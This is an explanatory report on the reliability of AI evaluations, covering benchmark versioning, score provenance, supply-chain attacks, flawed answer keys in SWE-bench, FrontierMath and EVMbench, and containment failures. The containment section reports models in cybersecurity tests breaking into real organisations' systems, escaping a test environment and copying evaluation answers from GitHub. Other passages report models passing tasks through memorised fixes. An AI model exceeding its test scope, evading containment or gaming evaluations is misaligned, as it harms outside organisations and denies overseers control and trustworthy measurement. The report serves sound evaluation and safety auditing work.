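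The package as a whole has a separate version, such as 0.22.0, which is a poor guide to whether scores are comparable. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the last digit rises for bug fixes, including repairs to scorers, so an update that many programmers would expect to be harmless may change a benchmark's results. The package's changelog helps because its entries give a task's new version in brackets whenever that version has changed.

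Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* demonstrates how to go back to an older version. The example is MLE-bench, in which an agent enters machine-learning competitions. A user who has version 4-B and wants 3-A does the following:

1. Look up 4-B in the benchmark's changelog, or search the Git history for the commit that introduced it.
2. Take the hash of the commit just before it.
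3. Install the package from that hash.
4. Print the task's version to confirm that it is 3-A, and run the evaluation.

In the example, GPT-4o wins a medal in 18.2% of the competitions (4 of 22) under version 3-A and 31.8% (7 of 22) under 4-B. Inspect Evals attributes the higher score to 4-B's longer time limit, which was raised to six minutes per competition. This explanation is plausible, but these results can't establish it. The difference is about one standard error (13 percentage points) if we treat the runs as independent, so it could easily be chance.

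The greater danger is that nobody notices the version change. In an example from Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a user tests GPT-4o under 3-A, updates the package, and then tests GPT-5 under 4-B. The share of valid submissions rises from 90.9% to 95.5% in the illustrative figures. The user would probably credit the newer model, although some or all of the gain could come from the extra time. The user could detect the change from the logs of the two runs, which record task versions 3 and 4.

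The user can repair the comparison by rerunning GPT-4o under the new version or by testing GPT-5 under the old one. If the user has results for ten older models, the second option takes one run instead of ten, but it keeps any fault that the new version fixed. The first option is impossible if a company has withdrawn the older model. Old versions can also stop working. Version 3-A was created because one of the competitions had become unavailable, and installing an earlier version doesn't restore it.

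Results from two logs with the same task version are not always comparable, although Inspect Evals states that they are. The version changes only if a contributor realises that an edit could affect results, and it doesn't track the software the evaluation depends on.

### Fixes to the framework

Inspect itself had eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. Several of the fixes in Inspect's *Changelog* concern scores or logs:

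- Two standard scorers had given full marks to an answer whenever the target became empty after text clean-up. Version 0.3.277 corrected this.
- The same version fixed simultaneous requests to different Hugging Face models. Inspect had answered them with the model and settings of the first request.
- Some evaluations that combine text with images had sent the text in the wrong place. Version 0.3.278 restored the intended order, and the maintainers warn that scores may shift on a rerun.
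- Until version 0.3.284, the logged inputs and outputs of a model could change if an agent later edited a message.

These faults were in the framework, so an evaluation's own commit hash and task version could stay the same after the fix. The second and fourth are especially awkward for an auditor because they could make the record itself wrong. The log might list a different model from the one that answered, or contain a message that differs from what the model received. An auditor who knows the framework version can look up such faults and judge whether they apply. Most affect only particular uses, and the changelog has no estimate of how many scores they altered.

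### One score and its record

Provenance is the record of where code, data and results came from and how people changed them. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model called Heron-2 scored 62% on LoanBench, a set of 200 questions about interest and loans. The model may run calculations in a container, and a model judge marks its answers. Both the models and the benchmark are invented. A full record of the score would look like this:

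| Entry | Recorded value | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Repository commit | `4e1b…c07` | The prompts, the agent program and the scorer's code |
| Task version | 2-B | Which other LoanBench scores are comparable |
| Dataset revision | `a93d…51f` | The exact questions and answer keys |
| Framework version | Inspect 0.3.277 | How Inspect built the prompts, and which known faults apply |
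| Container digest | `sha256:7c2e…` | The software that the model could use |
| Tested model and date | Heron-2, from its developer's service, 8 October 2026 | Which model answered, as far as a name and date can identify it |
| Model judge | Kestrel-1, same date, with a hash of its instructions | Which model graded the answers, and on what instructions |
| Run settings | Temperature 0, one attempt, all 200 questions, ten-minute limit | Whether another run had the same conditions |

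If the record didn't include the dataset revision, a later score could be hard to interpret. Suppose a second laboratory tests Heron-2 in November and gets 68%, after 12 of LoanBench's answer keys, or 6% of the questions, have been corrected since the first test. A reader who knew the revision could mark the stored October answers against the new keys and see whether they also reach 68%. Without it, the reader can't tell which keys the first laboratory used, and the improvement might come from the corrected keys, an unannounced update to the model, or chance.

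*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* uses the term "re-scoring" for marking stored answers again. Re-scoring gives the same result every time if the scorer is ordinary code. Asking the model all the questions again repeats only the conditions of the run, and the answers may differ. A score is therefore much easier to check if the laboratory keeps the raw answers.

If the judge's entry is missing too, the six remaining entries still look like a careful record, but a reader can't rule out that Heron-2 graded its own answers, as happens by default in Inspect's tutorial. The reader also can't look up the judge's error rate or repeat the grading. Even a complete entry may not be enough to repeat the grading later. *CARE-MH* (2026) could not fully reproduce a mental-health benchmark whose hosted judges were no longer available.

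If the laboratory repeats the test, the run settings should include the rule for combining the results. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, compared eight versions of open models on a task that involved working out a prompt's structure. Two equally defensible rules for combining repeated rounds of testing gave different results for four of the eight versions and moved the study's overall figure by seven percentage points.

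Software can write much of the record automatically. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations with model judges, saves the code's commit, the library versions, all settings including defaults, the user's command, and hashes of the judge's prompts. These five elements aren't enough to fully reconstruct an evaluation that used a hosted judge, because the judge may change under the same name, though *JudgeArena* describes them as sufficient for any evaluation.

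A record can also be false if someone edits the scorer on their own machine but reports the hash of the published version. Ruling this out requires signed proof of the run, which a later section covers.

### Two weak points in the register

The results on a register page can come from an older commit than the one users download, because an author may update the listing and keep the old results. Inspect Evals asks authors to consider rerunning the evaluation if the update changes its behaviour, but doesn't require them to. A page may therefore show a score from a faulty scorer beside instructions for installing the repaired one.

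Readers can detect this by comparing the two hashes in the entry and, if they differ, checking what changed between the commits. The score still applies if only the documentation was corrected, but if the scorer changed, the score came from code that the page no longer recommends. Few readers will do this, but a program could easily compare the hashes and put a warning on the page.

The other weak point is that no admission check enforces the requirement to pin external assets such as datasets. *About the Register*, from Inspect Evals, lists this as the last of four requirements for an author's repository and refers authors to the user guide for details. But the guide and the submission instructions in *Prepare Eval For Submission* list only the first three. As of June 2026, an author who followed the guide could therefore miss the requirement and still be listed.

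The project reviews an entry again only when someone edits it. If the code downloads the latest version of a dataset, the dataset's owner can therefore replace every question after the listing goes live without triggering a new review.

The older evaluations in the package are slightly better protected because Inspect Evals lists their assets in a manifest, `ASSETS.yaml`. Contributors run checks that refresh this file before they submit a change. The manifest lets a reviewer see in one place what the evaluations depend on, but it pins an asset to one version only if the entry includes an exact revision or a fingerprint of the file.

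Auditors can also protect themselves by keeping a copy of the files. The UK AI Security Institute describes how to download a package's assets on one machine and copy them to an offline machine, which must have the same version of Inspect Evals. Licences may prevent auditors from publishing their copy, but publishing a fingerprint of the files would let others check whether theirs match.

### Shared formats for results

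Records are much easier to compare when they share a format. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched a shared format called Every Eval Ever. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and a public database of results that use it. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats.

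An Every Eval Ever record covers one run of an evaluation. It contains the model, the settings, the scores with an explanation of how to read them, and the source of the result, including whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test. An optional second file holds the individual questions, answers and scores. Converters create these records from the logs of Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, and the Inspect converter also keeps the judge's name and instructions if the log contains them. Contributors can then send a result to Hugging Face. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the result appears on the model's page with a link to the full record.

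Explaining the score prevents some simple mistakes. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. One program gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard text, and another gave 8.79. The model predicted the text equally well both times, but the first program averaged the error over tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and the second over words.

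The format requires few entries so that contributors can submit old and incomplete results. A record must include its creation time, but the time of the test is optional, even though readers need it to interpret a score from a hosted model. The format has no main field for a repository commit or a container digest, although contributors can add these in free-form fields.

Many of the records are too sparse to trace a score. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of results include the temperature and 27% include the name of the service that ran the model. If every result is weighted equally, the service is missing or unknown for about 98%. About 70% of the results come through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, so the low figures partly reflect what papers leave out. Laboratories may have better private records. Refusing incomplete results would have left the database nearly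 empty, and accepting them at least lets readers see which details are missing.

Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record. They have to publish a correction or retraction, which keeps the history visible. The database also keeps conflicting results, such as the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, along with the details that distinguish them.

Batzner and colleagues tested whether such records help explain discrepancies by rerunning three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and comparing each item's score with the published one. On one benchmark, WikiFact, about 92% of the scores agreed, and they attribute the rest to randomness in the models' answers. On another, one model's published answers were all empty and had scored zero, whereas the new run produced real answers with low scores. The way HELM's original run served the model seems to have caused the difference.

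In one test of matching product descriptions, the old and new runs had no items in common. Both had used the same HELM recipe for selecting examples, but the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different examples. Comparing the two average scores would have meant comparing two different tests. The researchers could see this only because the records included the individual items. They could not explain every smaller disagreement, because some details of the runs were never recorded and a shared format can't recover them.

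## Is other people's evaluation code safe to run?

Running someone else's evaluation means running their code, often on a machine that stores keys to paid model services. The evaluation's author may have written harmful code, or someone may have tampered with a library that the evaluation installs. Both mainly threaten the person who runs the evaluation. The environment may also fail to contain the tested model, which could then act on systems outside the test. This mainly threatens outsiders.

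### Harmful code in the evaluation itself

An evaluation written for Inspect is a Python program that runs with its user's permissions, so it can read the user's files and keys and send them elsewhere. The Docker container in the capture-the-flag example doesn't prevent this, because the code that loads the questions and scores the answers runs outside the container.

Loading a dataset can also run code. Before version 4.0.0, Hugging Face's datasets library could run a loading script that came with a dataset. Files in Python's pickle format, which some researchers use to store data, can run commands when a program opens them.

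Reading the source works fairly well against crude attacks. A reviewer can look for places where the program contacts the network, starts other programs or reads credentials, and ask whether the task, such as testing arithmetic, requires it. The register's security check looks for several such signs. Review is harder for a cybersecurity evaluation, which may legitimately contain attack code. A reviewer can also miss code that downloads its harmful part only when it runs. It's therefore sensible to run an unfamiliar evaluation in a disposable virtual machine, using an API key with a low spending limit.

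### Why clean source is not enough

An evaluation that names ten libraries may install a hundred, because those libraries have dependencies of their own. Users of the register install them all themselves, and Inspect Evals lists no admission check that covers them. Reviewing the evaluation's source code shows which libraries it uses, but not what they contain.

Reading the source of every library wouldn't settle the matter either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the original argument in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It concerns the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Thompson described how to alter a compiler in two ways:

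1. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both alterations to that version.

The attacker compiles this altered compiler once and then deletes the alterations from its source code. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong, but the installed compiler still contains the alterations and adds them to any new compiler it builds from the clean source. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code.

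Attackers of Python libraries can usually use simpler methods. Most users install libraries from PyPI, Python's public package registry, where packages are uploaded separately and may not match the source on GitHub. In March 2026, attackers bypassed the normal release process of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call models from many companies through one interface, and published two malicious versions that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Programs that test agents often use LiteLLM, so the attack could plausibly have reached people running evaluations, though it isn't known how many of them installed the malicious versions.

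A lockfile would have protected a team that had pinned an earlier version, but a lockfile created while the poisoned version was current would have pinned the poisoned version.

### Signatures, build records and rebuilding

A signature on a package shows that someone holding a particular key approved exactly these files. Checking the signature reveals changes made after signing, for example on a download server, but the signer may have approved an unsafe package, or someone may have stolen the key.

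Build provenance is more informative. It records which system built a package, from which commit and with which instructions, so an auditor can check that the package came from the source they read. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard that began at Google, grades provenance by level. The first build level requires only that the record exist. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At the third, the service also prevents builds from interfering with each other and prevents the project's own build steps from accessing the signing key.

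Provenance records can expose some malicious releases but not all, as an attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, shows. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into four releases. Two went through the project's own automated build, so they had genuine provenance. The attackers uploaded the other two with a stolen credential and no provenance. A user who required provenance would have rejected only those last two.

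Reproducible builds help people detect tampering during the build. A project's build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions on the same source gets bit-for-bit identical files. If independent people rebuild a package and their fingerprints differ from the published one, something is wrong with the published package or with somebody's build. They could still miss the tampering in Thompson's compiler if they all used it. David A. Wheeler's remedy is to build the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source again, and compare the output with the original compiler. To escape detection, an attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers in compatible ways.

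These methods link an installed package to its source, and evaluations used for important decisions should include them. But they can't show whether a test machine is connected to the internet.

### Tests that reached real companies

The company Irregular tests models for dangerous cybersecurity skills before release. Developers often reduce a model's safeguards for such tests to measure what it can do. In 2026, models from four developers entered real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests because the test machines had unintended internet access.

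The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a statement by OpenAI (2026), and press reports. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports Meta's statement, and Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) covers Google's statement. Some later details come from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

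| Developer | Disclosed | Date of the incidents | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a fourth case in September | January onwards | In the three original cases, models entered three organisations' systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. A harmful package ran on 15 outside systems. |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Not stated | A model broke into one real website. |
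| Meta | 5 August | Early July | A model obtained information and changed a website's database. |
| Google | 18 September | May | A model entered three companies' systems. Google reports no damage. |

The victim counts can't simply be added together, because models from several developers attacked the same domain. The harmful package belongs with these containment failures rather than with LiteLLM, because a model being tested published it and it harmed outsiders.

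In Anthropic's tests, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for taking harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Google does not regard its case as misalignment. Whichever view is right, a working barrier would have stopped the models from reaching these organisations.

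### What was Irregular responsible for?

Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it designed the scenario at the centre of the incidents, chose the fictional company's name and provided the simulated network. It normally checks that such names don't belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known domain. The models' instructions gave the correct addresses inside the simulation, and most runs stayed within it. In a handful, the model targeted the real domain instead.

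The parties explain the open connection differently. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with its partner and says neither company knew of the fault until July. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to EconoTimes, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and cited time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

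According to these statements, Irregular was mainly responsible for the network. But the developers supplied models with reduced safeguards without making sure the environment was sealed, and Anthropic wrote the prompt with the false claim about internet access. To its credit, Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic reports three incidents, each in a different scenario. Irregular may mean the scenario with the unlucky name, which was involved in only one of the three. All three incidents involved the open connection. If that connection was the real fault, disabling one scenario would not have been enough, and every other test on the same network needed checking.

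The fault also lasted for months. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January, but the company found its first three cases only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a different incident. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not disclose whether other clients were affected. Google confirmed six weeks later that it was. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had informed the developers in late July.

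Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree with its customers on a written description of each test's setup, and to recheck fictional names before every run. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. A promised white paper on safe testing still had no publication date in early November.

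Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules for its partners. Test environments must have no internet access by default, and partners must verify the configuration before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another. Prompts should now tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access.

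### Inspecting the environment that actually runs

A source review can catch some containment faults, such as an evaluation that runs model-written code without a container or a configuration file that permits network access. Inspect Cyber, a package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this easier because, according to AISI, it describes the required infrastructure in a separate file. But such a file records what the author intended. The machine's firewall, the cloud provider's settings and the surrounding network may all differ from it, and most of these are outside the repository.

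An auditor therefore has to inspect the deployed configuration as well. This means starting the environment exactly as the test will use it, trying to reach an outside address from the machine the model will control, and confirming that the attempt fails. Somebody has to repeat the check whenever the setup changes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary US guidance issued by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, makes verifying containment a condition for resuming after an incident. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, limits on outgoing connections and shutdown mechanisms all work.

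A direct check is far more efficient than waiting for harm to appear in transcripts. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read 100 of those transcripts at random would have had a 0.4% chance of seeing a harmful one. A connection test on an affected machine could have exposed the fault before the first run.

The result of the check should go into the permanent record with the commit and the container digest. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration three months later can tell a customer which runs used it. The evaluator probably can't do so without a dated record of the configuration.

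This kind of inspection can miss unknown software flaws. In July, OpenAI's models used one to break out of a test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems. A check of the environment's settings would probably have found it properly closed.

AISI had a different problem in the same month, when it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI. The configuration worked as intended, but the instructions did not explain how the models could use the internet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests and, by 1 October, had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its evaluations.

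People still disagree about how much internet access a test should allow. In an open letter, 499 signatories, including AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default (InfoCom, *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*, 2026). Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers have internet access, and a test without it may underestimate the danger. Disconnection seems the right default, with a short list of permitted addresses for tests where access is justified.

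Open access can also spoil the measurement. InfoCom reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model got around a test environment's restrictions and copied the evaluation's answers from GitHub.

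## What has expert review of evaluation suites found, and what has it missed?

A securely contained evaluation can still mark good answers wrong. Some benchmark authors have tried to prevent this by having specialists check every task, but later audits of the same benchmarks found problems the specialists had missed. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software.

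### How 93 developers screened SWE-bench

Each SWE-bench task comes from a GitHub issue, usually a user's report of a fault, in one of twelve open-source Python projects. A programmer resolved the issue with a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that included tests. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It succeeds if its own fix passes those tests without breaking anything that worked before.

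Tests written to confirm one particular fix are also used to grade every other possible fix, often inaccurately. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. To pass, a model's fix had to issue a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

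OpenAI worked with 93 professional developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. For each task, three developers separately rated how underspecified the issue was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI excluded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. Developers could also report other serious problems, such as tests that were easy to game, in a free-text field.

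This procedure removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged vague descriptions in 38.3% and unfair tests in 61.1%. OpenAI thought the rule was probably too strict, but preferred losing some good tasks to keeping bad ones. It kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks and named them SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the procedure removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

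### What the audit of February 2026 examined

Progress on SWE-bench Verified later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

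The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a valid fix that uses another one crashes before any test runs. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, came from a pull request that resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three even though the model is given only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

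OpenAI summarises this by saying that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. That is slightly too strong, because the figure includes the seven miscellaneous cases. Without them it would be 54.3%.

Both percentages describe only the 138 audited tasks, which are 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, and unfair tests should be most common among such tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, and this is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362. Those 362 probably contain fewer tests that reject good solutions, because o3 passed them consistently. They may well contain tests that accept bad solutions, but an audit of tasks that a model failed is unlikely to find such tests.

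A model that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little to measure. But some models passed tasks that looked unfair. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1, so the model had probably learned about the parameter in training.

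OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for signs of memorised answers. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact task text for at least some tasks. Unfair tests do more harm when some models have seen the answers, because they favour those models as well as lowering scores overall. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

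Each of the 82 faulty tasks had passed review by three developers in 2024 without a severe rating. Some of those developers may have noticed the fault and considered it minor, since a rating of 1 didn't exclude a task. The later reviewers also had better clues about where to look, because by 2026 a strong model's repeated failure on a task was reason to suspect the task. In August 2024 the best agents solved about 20% of SWE-bench, so a failure was almost no evidence that a task was unfair.

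OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and had little to gain from exposing faults in its own work. But it also sells models that the benchmark ranks, and any developer would prefer to attribute the remaining failures to faulty tests. The published examples include the issue text and the failing test, so readers can check those examples themselves.

### The replacement was worse

In the same February publication, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, developed by Scale AI. It admitted that the benchmark was "not perfect", but had found fewer signs of memorised answers there. OpenAI had not yet examined in depth whether the tests were fair, which is a separate problem from memorisation. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation.

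The audit began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways:

- AI agents with access to each project's code ran the tests and studied the failed attempts. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
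- Five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the issue, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. The last column of the table is an inference from the descriptions.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
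| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that a reader could not reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests miss part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

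The engineers and the agent review chose overlapping fault types for 74% of the tasks the agent review had categorised. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The 2024 screening had no scale for this fault, only the free-text field.

The two totals are fairly close, but both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so their agreement is no evidence about the other 445, which never had a deeper review. The engineers also knew they were looking at a suspicious subset. "Not broken" was never the most common verdict on a flagged task, which could mean that the filter was accurate or that people who expect faults tend to find them. OpenAI could have tested both possibilities with little extra work by mixing in a few dozen unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which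 they were.

The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified is a share of 138 selected tasks, while the 30% figure for its recommended replacement is a share of the whole public set, so the two figures don't show that SWE-bench Verified was the worse benchmark. As a share of the whole set, the minimum is 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified and roughly 30% for its replacement.

Models can still pass "broken" tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, but a model that failed all 200 of the tasks in the lower estimate could score at most 72.6%. The top models must therefore have passed more than fifty of them, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions. Models may also have copied some answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark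 because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, which a later section discusses.

OpenAI attributes the faults mainly to the source of the tasks. Programmers write pull requests for colleagues who have followed the discussion, and their tests confirm one change without defining what any correct change must do. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluation. The retraction was embarrassing, but its timing is a reason for some caution. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that it came as OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scale AI is not known to have replied publicly.

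### FrontierMath's answer keys

Writing tasks specifically for evaluation does not prevent errors either. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised a full human review.

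The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the original total as 350, so the update corrected or removed 42% of the problems. The share was similar for the 50 hardest problems (38%) and the rest (43%). The overall share exceeded the third that Epoch had announced in May, so later work must have turned up more errors.

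Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the ranking stayed similar. The old version was therefore reasonable for comparing models' mathematical ability but poor for measuring how good any of them was, and that measurement matters more to someone who wants to know how close models are to research-level work.

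Epoch published an unflattering number from a review of its own product, which is evidence of its honesty. But outsiders can't check most of the corrections, because only twelve problems are public. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it also owns 300 of the questions and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. This gives OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, access to answers that its competitors lack.

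### The disputed vulnerabilities in EVMbench

Epoch and OpenAI both audited benchmarks they had written or recommended. An outside company challenged the answer key of EVMbench, which OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, released in February 2026. EVMbench tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Its answer key came from earlier security audits, many of them public contests.

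OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the benchmark in March. It concentrated on audits dated after August 2025, which the tested models were least likely to have seen in training. It disputes four flaws that the benchmark labels as high severity and argues that the described attacks don't work:

- An attacker supposedly drains a pool of money by repeating a withdrawal before the first one has finished. OpenZeppelin answers that each repeat still reduces the attacker's balance. If the balance would fall below zero, the programming language cancels the whole transaction.
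- An attacker supposedly reuses a signed payment voucher on a different network. But the signature covers the identity of the network, so it is invalid elsewhere.
- An attacker supposedly makes a subtraction go below zero and wrap round to a huge number. The contract uses a version of the language that stops such calculations by default.
- An attacker supposedly cancels one order twice and gets two refunds. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one.

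If OpenZeppelin is right, the benchmark penalises an agent that correctly finds nothing and rewards one that reports an imaginary flaw. The company says these are not differences of opinion about severity. Its arguments are specific enough for any competent programmer to test by running the attack against the contract, which makes them stronger than an expert's general verdict.

The four bad labels probably affect scores less than OpenZeppelin suggests when it writes that they are enough to reorder a leaderboard. They make up 3% of the 120 flaws OpenZeppelin counted in the benchmark, so if each flaw counts equally, they could only reorder agents with very similar scores. The benchmark's overall error rate is unknown because OpenZeppelin reviewed only a subset of unstated size. All four bad labels also concern contracts from a single project, Tempo, so they may be a poor guide to the rest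 of the benchmark.

OpenZeppelin has several interests in this debate. It sells the human expertise it recommends for checking benchmarks, it was preparing its own AI security work, and it wrote the library that protects the payment vouchers in the second example. BlockSec, another blockchain security company, published its own critique of EVMbench. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* reports that BlockSec tried more model configurations and more recent incidents, and concluded that EVMbench may have been too optimistic about replacing human auditors.

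We know of no public reply from OpenAI or Paradigm to the four objections. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives the number of flaws as 117, but without a stated reason for the change, we can't treat it as a concession.

### Why careful people miss these faults

These benchmarks contained errors even though none was careless work. One reason is that people who know the intended solution read it into the instructions. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told the 2024 developers to consider an engineer who gets only the text of the issue, but the developers could also see the tests. To someone who has just seen `get_annotation` in the tests, it can seem an obvious name for the function. Task writers are even more prone to this problem because they often wrote the instructions with one solution in mind.

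Reviewers also tend to judge the parts of a task separately. In the sympy task, the description clearly explains one fault, and the tests correctly check three repairs. Each would look fine to a reviewer who read it alone. The mismatch appears only when someone goes through the tests line by line and looks for each requirement in the description. The two rating scales of 2024 may have made this comparison less likely, because they scored the description and the tests separately.

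A reference solution can violate a task's instructions and still pass its tests. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes an example from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks that received an average of three hours of human review each. The task is to recognise internet addresses in a log. The reference solution accepts some addresses with extra leading zeros, contrary to the instructions, but no test includes such an address, so running the solution against the tests doesn't reveal the error. In another task, a model has to recover lost changes and merge them into a website's main version, but the tests check only the final contents of the files. The finished files are in a folder that the model can open, so it could copy them instead.

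Gabor found these faults with a language model's help and then checked them himself. He discloses a fellowship at Fulcrum, a company that builds tools for such audits, but the two faults are easy to verify from the task files.

Experts can also check different tests from the ones users download. Gabor's example is LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark by medallists in international contests. The benchmark's paper describes how expert testers on the contest site Codeforces try to break every set of tests before a contest. But the benchmark's public files contain different tests, some of which let wrong solutions pass. Gabor acknowledges that the official leaderboard may use the better tests.

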